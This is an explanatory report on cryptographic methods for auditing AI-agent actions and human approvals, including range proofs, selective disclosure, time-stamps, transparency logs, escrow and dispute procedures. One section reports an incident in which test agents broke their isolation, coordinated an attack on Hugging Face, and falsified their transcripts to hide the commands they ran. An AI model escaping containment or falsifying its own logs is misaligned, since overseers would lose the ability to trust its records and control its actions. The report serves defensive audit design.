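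The company can use the Pedersen commitments from the previous section. Let *L* be Ana's limit and *A* the amount, both in units of 100,000 euros. The shareholder has a commitment to each:

*C*_L = *g*ᴸ*h*ʳ and *C*_A = *g*ᴬ*h*ˢ

If she divides the first by the second, she gets a commitment to *L* − *A*. The limit covered the amount if this difference is not negative.

Suppose *L* is 30 and *A* is 24, so the difference is 6, or 0110 in binary. The company seals the four binary digits separately, from *B*₀ for the last digit to *B*₃ for the first. It chooses the random numbers so that

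*B*₀ × *B*₁² × *B*₂⁴ × *B*₃⁸ = *C*_L ÷ *C*_A

The shareholder can check this multiplication. If each sealed digit is really 0 or 1, the difference must be between 0 and 15.

The company still has to prove that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. If the digit in *B* is 0, then *B* is a power of *h*, and if it is 1, then *B* ÷ *g* is a power of *h*. The company must show that it knows the exponent in one of these two cases.

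The company could prove a single case by answering a random challenge, using the same kind of calculation as in a Schnorr signature. Someone who knows the challenge in advance can fake the answer without knowing the exponent. So the shareholder picks one random number and lets the company split it into two challenges that add up to it. The company can choose one challenge beforehand and fake that answer, but the shareholder's number then fixes the other challenge, which the company can answer only if it knows the exponent. The shareholder sees two valid answers and can't tell which is fake.

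If the limit were 20, the difference would be −4. These calculations keep only remainders, so −4 becomes a number hundreds of digits long. That number doesn't fit into four binary digits, so the company could not complete the proof.

On 10 March Ana's limit was 20 units, because the board had lowered it from 30 a week earlier. A dishonest company could use its old commitment to 30, and every calculation would still be correct. The shareholder therefore has to see the dates of each limit in plain text and confirm with a custodian which commitment was in force.

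### A prototype for AI agents

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* appeared in July 2026, with a revised version in September. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* describes a prototype in which an agent sends a zero-knowledge proof to a gateway before it acts. The proof is meant to show that:

- the agent knows the secret behind its public identifier;
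- the proof belongs to one particular plan, of which the gateway sees only the hash;
- the plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy a fixed policy.

The gateway separately rejects expired requests and random numbers that an agent has used before.

The secret belongs to the agent, so the proof doesn't show that any person approved the plan. A company could perhaps give the secret to Ana's device and include her limit among the private attributes, but the prototype doesn't do this.

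Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, preparing the data took 62 milliseconds on average, creating the proof took 352 and checking it took 309. These times include starting the software, so the check alone may be much faster. The proof was 805 bytes long. The delay is negligible for payments that wait for a human anyway.

The prototype expresses the policy and the other checks as 531 equations, which seems too few to include a SHA-256 calculation, since that usually needs tens of thousands. The prototype may therefore hash the plan outside the proof. If so, the proof wouldn't show that the policy check used the same plan that was hashed.

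The paper lists ten limitations. Nobody independent has audited the equations, and the security arguments are only sketches. The proof method, Groth16, needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret values from it could forge proofs. It would also fail against a quantum computer. Changing the policy means building a new set of equations, and the proof doesn't explicitly identify the policy version, which is the information the shareholder needed about Ana's limit. Nor can it show that the agent then carried out the plan it had permission for. (One passage still describes an agent identifier without randomness, but the current prototype adds a random number.)

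Bulletproofs look like a better choice for a simple check of a limit. They are zero-knowledge proofs designed to show that a number lies in a range, and they don't need the secret setup.

### Hiding the approver's name until a challenge

The company may also want to hide Ana's name, because criminals who know which director approves large payments could threaten or deceive her. But the auditor must be able to learn the name if there is a dispute.

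Chaum and van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. For example, a group manager gives each of five directors a signing key, and outsiders have one public key for the whole group. A signature proves that one of the directors signed, but not which one. An opening authority can identify the signer with a tracing key. A common design encrypts the signer's identity in the signature and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted identity is correct.

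*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) extended this to approvals that need several people. In one of its examples, three of five bank executives must authorise a transfer. With FROST, nobody could later prove which three had signed, while separate signatures would show their names to everyone. The paper's scheme hides the names from the public but lets the holder of the tracing key identify the signers.

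In outline, the three executives sign, and a program called the combiner encrypts their signatures and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted data contains enough valid ones. Outsiders learn neither who signed nor how many signatures the bank requires. The tracing key decrypts the signatures. Boneh and Komlo warn that this outline needs further protections. They also give more efficient versions, including one in which a signature for a group of five has 24 values and takes up about 770 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for an ordinary Schnorr signature.

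Whoever holds the tracing key can identify the approvers. Boneh and Komlo suggest that the organisation or a trusted party could hold the key, or several parties could share it. If Ana's company holds it, managers could secretly find out who approved an unpopular payment and punish them. The company could also destroy the key before an audit, so nobody could use it to identify the approvers. An outside holder is less likely to protect the company but could still identify the approvers of every payment, including those nobody has challenged.

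Tracing leaves no mark on a signature, so a director wouldn't know that someone had traced it. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticises the 2022 scheme for leaving tracing unrestrained, and proposes that hidden witnesses take part. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, object that the 2022 scheme relies on an honest combiner and an honest tracer, and they spread both roles over several parties. The combiner's honesty matters because the combiner knows who signed even without the tracing key.

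A sensible minimum for Ana's company would be to split the tracing key among the same three parties as the key to its records. The auditor should also ask for evidence as well as a name, since a dishonest tracer could accuse the wrong director. In Boneh and Komlo's basic construction, the tracer can give the auditor the decrypted signatures to check against each director's public key. In a group signature scheme, the auditor should ask who created the directors' keys. If the group manager created them and kept copies, the manager could sign as Ana.

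### True fragments that mislead

The main objection to selective disclosure is that the revealed fields can all be genuine and still give a false impression. Suppose Ana typed this reason on 10 March: "Final instalment. Approved only once the bank has confirmed the supplier's new account." The gateway can't interpret free text, so it sent the money 21 seconds later. The bank had not confirmed the account, which belonged to a fraudster.

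In September, the company reveals the five permitted fields:

| Field | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| Name | Ana Ruiz |
| Role | Finance director |
| Action type | Payment |
| Amount | 2,400,000 euros |
| Time | 14:03:20 on 10 March |

Ana's signature is valid and all five hashes match. The auditor concludes that Ana approved the payment, although she approved it only on a condition that the company ignored.

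With SD-JWT, the auditor could easily miss that fields were withheld. Her software removes the unmatched hashes from its output, so the result looks like a complete record with five fields. She could count the hashes in the original file and find three left over. But SD-JWT also allows decoys, which are random hashes that don't correspond to any field, so she couldn't be sure that the company had withheld anything.

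Someone other than the company could also remove the condition. If the company gave its insurer the whole record, the insurer could drop the reason before passing the file on, and the file would still be valid. SD-JWT has an optional feature called key binding, in which the holder signs the exact selection of fields. This would expose the insurer's change, but not a misleading selection by the company itself.

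#### Fields that nobody can hide

The record should have a separate field for conditions that the company must always show. If Ana sets no condition, the field contains "none", which reveals nothing confidential.

Terbu, Fett and Campbell's Internet-Draft, *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)* (2026), lets the publisher of a record type write such rules, specifying which fields the issuer must include and which the holder may hide. Some fields must always be visible, including the expiry date and any information for checking whether the issuer has withdrawn the record. The draft lets the holder hide the time of issue, which would be a bad choice for approvals.

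The rules must make the conditions field both compulsory and impossible to hide. If the field is compulsory but the company may hide it, the auditor can't tell whether it is hidden or was never there, and the draft forbids her to treat its absence as the issuer's mistake.

The software could also use SD-JWT's nested fields to put the condition and the hash of the amount inside one larger field. The auditor needs the larger field to check the amount, so the company can't reveal the amount without the condition.

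Neither method helps if Ana types her condition into the reason field. The approval screen should show her where to enter conditions, and the gateway should block payment until someone has confirmed that they are met.

#### Marks where something is missing

*Selective Disclosure for Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026) is an Internet-Draft that covers receipts for transfers of authority from one AI agent to another. Every receipt contains commitments to the same seven fields, even if some are empty, so a recipient who gets three fields knows that the holder has withheld four.

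Sabey's verification software also gives each field a status:

- **grounded**, if the evidence needed to check the field is there and supports it;
- **disclosed**, if the field is visible but some of that evidence is missing;
- **undisclosed**, if the holder has withheld it.

If a visible field contradicts visible evidence, the software rejects the receipt. Sabey warns that a receipt can pass verification even when the visible evidence supports almost none of it, so recipients should rely on the status of each field. If the holder opens everything, the software also checks the whole set for consistency. Sabey bans decoys because they would prevent anyone from telling whether a receipt was fully open.

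The company could adopt this format for Ana's record. The auditor would see "reason: undisclosed" and could ask about it, but she wouldn't know whether the reason contained a harmless note or the condition that changed what the record meant.

In Sabey's format, an ordinary succession receipt can link to an authorisation receipt such as Schrock's, but that link isn't among the seven fields. The selective version doesn't show whether the original had such a link, so a receipt could count as complete while leaving out the evidence that a person approved the transfer.

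Sabey expects the issuer to check the full receipt before releasing it, and advises the holder to check it again when it arrives. These checks give weak protection if one company is both issuer and holder, because no outsider then sees the full receipt.

#### A neutral reader

The auditor and the company could agree on someone who may read everything, such as a lawyer bound to secrecy. The company gives the lawyer all eight fields and their salts. The lawyer hashes them, confirms that they produce the root Ana signed, and answers a question the auditor wrote: "Does anything in the withheld fields limit, contradict or change what I have seen?" The lawyer signs the answer together with the root, so the auditor knows it refers to the same record.

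In this case, the lawyer would report that the approval was conditional and could quote the condition without naming the supplier. The company couldn't do this with the sealed field, because a field can only be opened in full.

A lawyer who depends on the company for work may be reluctant to give an unwelcome answer, so the auditor should have a say in who is chosen. The procedure costs too much to use for every routine payment, but it's the only remedy here that can catch a condition in an unexpected place. The lawyer can judge only what is in the record. If Ana rang a colleague at 14:03:30 to withdraw her approval and nobody wrote it down, all eight fields would still look in order.

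## Outside logs: proving time and finding missing records

The lawyer can check only the record the company gives him, and he can't tell from it when the company sealed it. If the company alone keeps the commitment, it can write a new record in September, hash it and throw the old commitment away. To prevent this, an outsider has to receive the commitment early and keep it where nobody at the company can change it. The auditor also needs to know whether the company left out any payments, but an outside commitment helps much less with that.

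### Keeping evidence out of the agents' reach

An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents, as well as their operators, may try to change the evidence. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers from two non-profits who spent six days at OpenAI.

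The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts, which record what each agent thought and did, so they looked for ways to falsify, edit or delete them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had in places made it look as if it had run a different command. These were all small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators found no agent that had edited a log afterwards, but they couldn't rule it out, partly because OpenAI reported that agents later broke into the company's infrastructure. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that these agents made mistakes.

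The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

If OpenAI had sent outsiders a commitment to each transcript every few minutes, the investigators could have ruled out later edits to anything already committed. They would also have known the latest time each part could have been written. But the commitments would not have exposed the substituted commands, because those entries were false when the software wrote them. Brömme cites the incident as a reason for a "black box" that works like a flight recorder, outside the environment that agents can influence. For Ana's company, this means the treasury agent may add entries to the log but must never be able to change or delete them.

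### Linking records in a chain

Haber and Stornetta proposed in 1991 that a time-stamping service link each record to the one before it. If *C*ₙ is the *n*th commitment and *t*ₙ the time when it arrives, the service calculates

*L*ₙ = *H*(*C*ₙ ‖ *t*ₙ ‖ *L*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose Ana's approval is entry 5,012. Anyone who changes it also changes *L*₅₀₁₂ and every later link. A company with the only copy of the chain can still change the entry, because it can recompute all the links in seconds. So somebody has to publish a link from time to time. From 1995, Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, printed a hash in the *New York Times* every week. To change an older entry unnoticed, a forger would also have had to change the hash in every printed copy.

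The chain shows the order in which the service received the commitments, and the newspaper shows that they existed by the day of printing. But a commitment can be made long after or long before the event it describes. With Schrock's receipts, the context that Ana signs includes the hash of the latest receipt in the log, so she could not have signed it before that receipt existed.

### Time-stamps and the 21 seconds

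RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, defines a faster method. The company sends a hash of the record to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result, called a token. The authority receives only the hash, so it never sees the record. The token shows that the hash existed no later than the stated time, as long as the authority's clock was right and nobody misused its key.

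To find out whether Ana approved before the payment, the auditor needs the latest time at which the approval could have come into existence and the earliest time at which the payment could have left. Suppose the company has every approval time-stamped at once:

| Time | Event | Who recorded the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:20 | Ana's device signs | The company |
| 14:03:24 | The authority issues a token for her signed approval | The authority, accurate to one second |
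| 14:03:41 | The gateway sends the payment | The company |
| 14:03:42 | The bank receives the payment order | The bank, accurate to two seconds |

The auditor can ignore both of the company's times. The approval existed by 14:03:25, and the bank received the order no earlier than 14:03:40, so the approval came first by at least 15 seconds. If the company had waited for its 15:00 batch, it would have had 56 minutes after the payment to ask Ana for a signature.

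The token must cover Ana's *signed* approval. A token for the action digest alone would show only that a description of the payment existed by 14:03:25, and the agent wrote that description before Ana saw it. The gateway should also wait for the token and check it before paying. If the authority is down, the payment has to wait, so a company with urgent payments needs a second authority.

The company can also prove that Ana signed before the bank received the payment, without comparing clocks. After she signs, the gateway could put the hash of her signed approval in the payment's reference field. Nobody could have known that hash before she signed, so the bank could not have received it earlier. The action digest would have to leave out the reference field, because the hash doesn't exist until Ana has signed. The auditor would depend on the bank's copy of the reference, which she could also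 use to match each approval to its payment.

### Append-only logs and consistency proofs

A thief who steals a time-stamping authority's key can issue backdated tokens in private. A public log makes this harder because others can see its contents. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, created a false certificate for Google. Issuers now enter their certificates in public append-only logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

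Such a log stores its entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs a **tree head**, which contains the tree's size, its root and the time. An inclusion proof shows that Ana's commitment is in the tree. A **consistency proof** shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose the auditor has the root of a log with six entries, and the log now has eight. In the notation of the previous section, the two roots are

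- old root = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆)
- new root = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *H*(*h*₅₆ ‖ *h*₇₈))

The log sends her *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. She uses the first two to rebuild the old root and all three to rebuild the new one. If both match, nobody has changed the first six entries, because a different entry would have given a different *h*₁₂₃₄ or *h*₅₆. For a log with a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes, and she doesn't have to read any entries.

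### Anchoring in a blockchain

A company that doesn't want to rely on one log or authority can put a hash in a public blockchain such as Bitcoin. Thousands of computers keep copies, and rewriting an old block would take an enormous amount of computing power. Services such as OpenTimestamps combine many hashes in a Merkle tree and put only the root in the blockchain, which keeps the cost low.

Bitcoin gives imprecise times, though. It adds a block every ten minutes on average, and its rules allow a block's stated time to be up to two hours ahead. Brömme adds that the order of entries in a blockchain may reflect fees, batching or delays rather than the order of events. In Brömme's design, a separate controller therefore numbers the events and links them by hash before anchoring them.

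In Brömme's example, a human analyst approves a repair to a cloud system and an agent carries it out. The organisation anchors commitments to six records, including the approval and the command. An auditor can later check that the stored records are unchanged by hashing them and comparing the results with the commitments. To establish that the approval came before the repair, she also needs an anchor for the approval that is older than the repair, or a reason to trust the controller's numbering. The paper describes an architecture and reports no tests of it.

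For Ana's approval, the methods would give these limits:

| Method | The approval existed by | What the auditor relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with a weekly newspaper notice | Sunday 15 March | Nobody can replace the printed copies |
| RFC 3161 token | 14:03:25 | The authority's clock and key |
| Public log with a new tree head every minute | 14:04:00 | The log's clock, and everyone seeing the same log |
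| Bitcoin | Some time that afternoon | Nobody can rewrite the blockchain |

Only the token is fast enough to show that she approved before the money left. The others would still show in September that the company had not written her record that summer. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact events, such as human approvals, individually and routine messages in batches. That seems sensible here because the company approves few payments of this size.

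### One log, two histories

A dishonest log operator can maintain two trees. Suppose the operator colludes with Ana's company and shows the auditor a tree with record A, in which the bank's name check passed, but shows a regulator a tree with record B, in which the check failed. The auditor and the regulator both get valid inclusion proofs, and each tree grows consistently, so neither can detect the fraud alone. If they compare tree heads for trees of the same size, they find two different roots. Because the operator signed both tree heads, they can also prove the fraud to others.

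Auditors and regulators rarely compare hashes with each other, so independent witnesses can do it for them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces this idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol by Syta and colleagues. Each witness stores the last tree head it signed. When the log presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the new tree extends the old one. The auditor accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

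If the auditor requires *q* signatures from *n* witnesses, two conflicting trees need *q* signatures each, so at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. One dishonest witness can therefore be enough to get both trees accepted when the auditor requires three signatures out of five, while requiring four raises the minimum to three dishonest witnesses. But if four are required, an outage at two witnesses stops the log from producing acceptable tree heads.

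Witnesses don't read the entries and can't tell whether Ana's record is true. They should be independent of the company and of one another, because five witnesses on servers that one administrator controls offer little more protection than one.

### SCITT and its draft for AI agents

In June 2026 the IETF published a general standard for such logs, RFC 9943. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it mainly for statements about software, such as lists of a program's components. The architecture is known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), and it works with any kind of signed statement. For Ana's approval, the process would be:

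1. The company signs a statement that contains the salted hash of her approval record. The log doesn't need the record itself.
2. The log service checks the company's signature and applies its registration rules.
3. It adds the statement to the log and notes the time.
4. It returns a receipt, which the auditor can check offline.

The service also has to record its registration rules in the log, and auditors with access must be able to repeat its checks. If the service accepted a statement against its rules, the auditors could find out. The company can also register the same statement with several services, which would all have to collude to give it a false date.

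The standard requires a log to show everyone the same history, but a receipt only has to contain an inclusion proof, and consistency proofs are optional. So an auditor who gets a receipt from the company, and never contacts the log or a witness, can't tell whether the log showed someone else a different history. Registering a statement also doesn't make it true. Birkholz and colleagues claim only that registration holds dishonest issuers accountable.

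*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts the SCITT standard to AI agents. It is an Internet-Draft and an individual submission, and its second version is dated 15 August. Each action gets a signed receipt that records what the agent did, whether the system allowed it, and the hash of the previous receipt.

#### The signer may not be the approver

A receipt can also name an approver, but the name is only text. Toraman warns that a receipt naming someone who has never had a key passes the same checks as one naming the real approver. The company's software could write "approved by Ana Ruiz" and sign it, and the log would register it. The auditor still needs Ana's own signed approval of this payment and evidence that she held the key.

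Registration has a similar problem. The receipt and the envelope around it can be signed with different keys, so a company could wrap a forged receipt in a valid envelope. Toraman therefore requires the log service to check both signatures and to refuse registration if it can't find the key for the receipt's signature.

#### A missing receipt proves little

The company could remove the newest receipts from the chain, and the shorter chain would still be valid. To detect this, the auditor needs a **checkpoint**, a separately signed statement of the latest receipt's number and hash. If she gets no checkpoint, Toraman requires her software to report that it can't tell whether receipts are missing, rather than that none are. If the checkpoint and the chain conflict, the software may report the conflict but not name a cause, since a deletion, a second version of the chain and a signing error can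 look the same. A dishonest company could withhold the checkpoint as well as the receipts, so the company should send every checkpoint to an outsider as soon as it is created.

The draft applies the same caution to other gaps. When the auditor asks whether a named person approved the payment, the possible results include four that are easy to confuse:

- **Not claimed:** the company never said that anyone approved it.
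- **Not provided:** the company says Ana approved it, but the auditor has received no acceptable evidence.
- **Not applicable:** the payment was too small to need approval.
- **Indeterminate:** the auditor has a signature but can't tell whether the key was Ana's.

None of these means that nobody approved the payment. The auditor can still refuse to accept the company's claim, because the company has to support it.

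The chain check is awkward for confidential records because it requires every receipt from the first one on. An auditor who is allowed to see only Ana's receipt can't use it. With a Merkle log, the auditor needs only the one entry and its proof.

The draft's reference program doesn't yet produce all the fields that registration requires, and Toraman knows of no published, repeatable demonstration of registering these receipts with an outside log.

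### Payments that never reach the log

All these methods protect only the records that somebody enters. If the company makes an unapproved payment and doesn't log it, the log looks the same as if the payment had never happened. Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints can't support a claim about *every* action if the audited party alone decides what to submit. The auditor needs a second record that the company doesn't write.

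Zhao notes that in experiments by Dai and colleagues, a log kept outside the agent software exposed all 28 omissions and fabrications, while the software's seal on its own log exposed none.

#### Making the claim specific enough to test

Zhao requires a claim to specify four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, "A person approves every external email" becomes a claim about every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a named policy. That policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email.

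Ana's company could make the same kind of claim: "Between 1 and 31 March, every payment above 100,000 euros from our three accounts had a signed approval from someone with a high enough limit before the bank received the order." The bank would supply the statements, and the company would supply the approvals with their outside time-stamps. The auditor would decide in advance that one proven exception refutes the claim, and that the claim is supported only if every payment has a valid approval.

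She then has to match the two sets of records in both directions, looking for payments on the bank's list that have no approval and for approvals that have no payment. An approval without a payment might be an abandoned request or a record that the company invented.

#### What a mismatch means

In the earlier example, the bank lists 40 payments but the company has approvals for only 39. The missing approval removes the support for the company's claim, but it doesn't prove that the agent acted without permission. In one of Zhao's invented cases, the agent's log is signed and passes every check, but it lists three emails while the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao calls the fourth email "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. The bank can help if it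 records which program or user submitted each payment.

A missing approval is stronger evidence when the record that should contain it is complete. That is why the email without a permission in Zhao's first example could contradict the firm's claim. In another case, the firm lost an hour of its permission log during a storage migration, so the missing permission doesn't show whether the email was authorised. The auditor should report the lost hour as a separate failing.

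Zhao's formal model treats a mail gateway run by another team as independent. That is reasonable if the auditor suspects only the agent and the people who run it. If she distrusts the whole company, only an outside record, such as the bank's, meets the model's assumption of independence, because management could tell both teams what to write. Even the bank's record is incomplete if the company has an account elsewhere that the auditor doesn't know about.

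#### A counter in the executor

Some actions have no outside record. If an agent deletes customer data from the company's own database, no bank or supplier sees it. Zhao advises sending important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control and having that component write the second record.

The component could contain a tamper-resistant counter that goes up by one with every action, and include the number in each signed receipt. If the auditor receives receipts 811, 812 and 814, she knows 813 is missing. The second box on Gubrud and Altmann's drone counted shots for the same reason. The numbers in Toraman's receipts are weaker evidence, because the software that writes the receipts also assigns the numbers and could act without writing a receipt.

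The company could still hide the most recent actions by withholding the records with the highest numbers, so an outsider should read the counter regularly. The counter also counts only actions that pass through it, so an administrator who deletes the data directly leaves no gap in the numbering. For payments, the bank could solve this by accepting only orders signed by the counter device.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

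Agents also call many services that send no statements. Figuera proposes that these services sign receipts for what they receive, in a protocol called Sello. It distinguishes the agent's owner from the operator that runs it, and aims to protect the owner from both the agent and the operator:

1. The agent presents a signed token that authorises its request and contains the owner's public encryption key.
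2. The service carries out the request or refuses it. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with its own key.
4. It sends the receipt to a public log with independent witnesses.
5. The owner searches the log for the token's hash, checks each receipt and decrypts it.

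An attacker who controls the agent can't substitute another encryption key, because the token's signature covers the owner's key. The attacker also can't forge a receipt without the service's signing key. A thief who steals that key could write any time in a receipt, so Sello relies on the time when the log added it. The owner rejects receipts logged after the service revoked the key but keeps earlier ones, including any forgeries the thief logged before the revocation.

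Figuera measured Sello's overhead on a laptop with a simulated log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes long, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These figures leave out the time needed to reach a real log, but the service can send the receipt after it answers the agent. The overhead is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from using Sello. The measurements don't cover how well Sello would catch a dishonest operator.

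Sello reduces the omission problem but doesn't solve it. An agent that uses only services outside the scheme leaves an empty log, just as if it had done nothing. A service could also collude with the operator. Even if the service is honest, the log could return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests that the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download and search the whole log, or services could send receipts to several logs.

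The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

At Ana's company, the bank would be the receiving service. Its receipt would show that the payment order arrived, but not that Ana approved it. The company is both the owner and the operator, so it would have the only key that opens the receipts. It could give the agent a new token for each payment it wanted to hide, and the auditor wouldn't know which hashes to search for. For payments, the auditor would do better to ask the bank to send her its list directly.

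## Escrow and challenge: how a challenger gets the record

The auditor can see from the bank's list that the company paid 2.4 million euros on 10 March, and from an outside log that it sealed some record that afternoon. She still has to get the record itself from the company, which may refuse, stall, claim to have lost the file or no longer exist. Escrow reduces this dependence by placing a commitment, a record or a key with a custodian before any dispute. A challenge procedure sets out who may ask for the record and what happens if nobody produces it.

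### Three kinds of escrow

| The custodian holds | Who can block access | Who can leak the contents | What survives if the company collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only commitments | The company | The company | A commitment that nobody may be able to open |
| Encrypted records, with the key split between the company, the custodian and a law firm, any two of whom can open them | Any two key holders, or the custodian if it has the only copy of the file | Any two key holders who have the file | The whole record, which the custodian and the law firm can open |
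| Readable records | The custodian | The custodian, its staff, or anyone who breaks in | The whole record |

With commitments alone, a challenge works only if the company cooperates. The treaty body for remote weapons has this problem. If Ana's company went bankrupt in August, the auditor would still have a valid commitment, but the liquidator would have little reason to search old servers for the matching record and salt.

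Encrypted escrow prevents the company from blocking access to the record. The law firm should also have a copy of the encrypted file, or the custodian could block access by withholding it. If each record has its own key, the key holders can open Ana's record without exposing the others. The weak point is the deposit, because the custodian can't tell whether a file contains an approval record or random noise. The key holders should open a few randomly chosen deposits soon after they arrive to check.

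A custodian that can read the records can check each one against its commitment when it arrives, and can later hand it over without anyone's help. But its archive of clients' large payments would attract thieves. This arrangement makes most sense if the custodian is a regulator that is allowed to see the records anyway. For Ana's company, whose supplier contract is confidential, encrypted escrow looks best.

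*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) describes a custodian that falls between these types. The Internet-Draft adapts the SCITT log standard so that the log is run by an "evidence custodian" with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The operator must submit one signed record for every "material action", such as transferring money, changing a contract or making a decision that materially affects someone. The custodian accepts a record only if the operator's software captured it within the previous 300 seconds and the record correctly continues the numbered hash chain.

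The custodian can read these records, but the company replaces each sensitive value with its hash before signing. Payment records must contain at least one such redaction. If the company collapsed, the auditor could still check the surviving record but might find only a hash where the payee should be. The draft specifies an unsalted SHA-256 hash, so the custodian could probably recover an amount or a well-known payee by guessing.

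The record also doesn't have to identify a human approver, because the fields for the person behind the action and a signed statement of their intent are optional. Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian could collude to invent or suppress records without being noticed by anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts. The draft, which expires on 15 October 2026, limits access to authorised purposes but doesn't set out how a challenger applies for it.

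### A challenge, step by step

The parties should agree on the procedure before any dispute, because afterwards the company has a reason to contest every step. *ADRP* (Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol; Stone, 2026) takes this approach for American businesses that trade through agents. Before its agent starts work, each business signs an arbitration agreement that specifies the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees.

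Ana's company could sign a similar agreement with its auditor, bank and insurer in January:

| Step | Rule agreed in January | What happens in September |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The auditor, the bank, the insurer, regulators and the approver may challenge | On 7 September the auditor shows her letter of appointment |
| Grounds | A stated reason for doubt, or selection in a random check | The supplier turned out to be a fraud |
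| Scope | One payment, and only the fields that the question needs | She asks for the name, role, amount, time and any conditions |
| Deadline | Ten working days, during which the company may delete nothing relevant | The record is due on 21 September |
| Opening | The company opens the record; if it doesn't, the other key holders do | The company delivers the fields and their proofs on 18 September |
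| Check | The commitment comes straight from the custodian | She checks the seal, the signature, Ana's key, her limit that day, the time-stamp and the bank's payment data |
| Ruling | An independent arbitrator answers each disputed claim separately | Ana's key approved this payment before it left, but the amount exceeded her limit |
| Refusal or loss | The company may not rely on the approval | Not needed |

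Separate answers matter because a single verdict of "approved" would hide the problem with Ana's limit.

Stone distinguishes disputes that software can settle from those that need an arbitrator. Software can find a broken hash chain, an expired authorisation or times in the wrong order. People (or, for smaller sums, a panel of AI models) decide whether the work was good enough or what an ambiguous instruction meant. The draft contradicts itself about agents that exceed their mandate, since one list assigns these disputes to software and a later table assigns them to arbitrators. In practice they can belong to either, because software can compare 2.4 million with a limit of two million, but if the board lowered the limit in a vaguely worded email, an arbitrator has to interpret the email.

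An arbitrator's ruling in this scheme is a new signed record that overrides the earlier evidence without deleting it. The arbitrator could use the same ruling to instruct the key holders to open Ana's record, so that none of them has to decide alone whether the auditor is entitled to see it.

Other parts of the draft suit refunds better than audits. A party has at most 14 days to dispute a transaction, after which silence counts as approval, so an auditor who arrived in September would be more than five months late. For audits, the right to challenge should last as long as the company has to keep the records. SwarmSync, the company behind the draft, also chooses the arbitrators, but the auditor should have a say.

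#### Refusal and loss

A company with a damaging record will refuse to open it if refusing has no consequences. The January agreement therefore treats approval as unproven if nobody produces the record. Ana may still have approved the payment, but the company shouldn't be able to blame her for a file it lost.

If the company can prove it lost the file in a fire, the arbitrator can accept other evidence, such as Ana's own copy of the receipt. If the company deleted the file after the auditor's first letter, the arbitrator can reasonably infer that the contents were damaging. With encrypted escrow, the other two key holders could still open the record in either case.

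#### Who may see what

Different challengers need different parts of the record. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Compliance*, a white paper from the company behind *Provable Authority*, set out what each audience should receive:

| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The person or business under review | Whether the transaction can proceed, needs more information, is under review or cannot proceed |
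| Authorised staff | Sources, matches, reviews and overrides, according to their role |
| Regulators, auditors and law enforcement | The evidence that the law entitles them to see |
| Payment and technology partners | The decision, its link to the transaction, and the proof they need to enforce it |

They also want a record of every access, so the company can see who read Ana's file. But an outsider who confirms that a decision record is genuine may still be unable to check the facts behind it. In the United States, for example, confidentiality rules protect banks' reports of suspicious activity. The auditor might be able to verify that the bank cleared a payment but not learn what the bank knew about the supplier.

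### Fishing for secrets and playing for time

A competitor with a minor grievance could use a challenge to learn the company's suppliers and prices. Stone tries to deter frivolous claims with a filing fee of 10% of the transaction, up to 1,000 dollars. Challengers who win get the fee back, while those who lose forfeit half if they brought new evidence and all of it if the claim was frivolous. On a payment of 2.4 million, the fee would be only 1,000 dollars, which wouldn't deter a competitor who expected to learn something valuable. Limiting each request to one payment and a few fields protects the company better, as does having a neutral lawyer read the sensitive parts.

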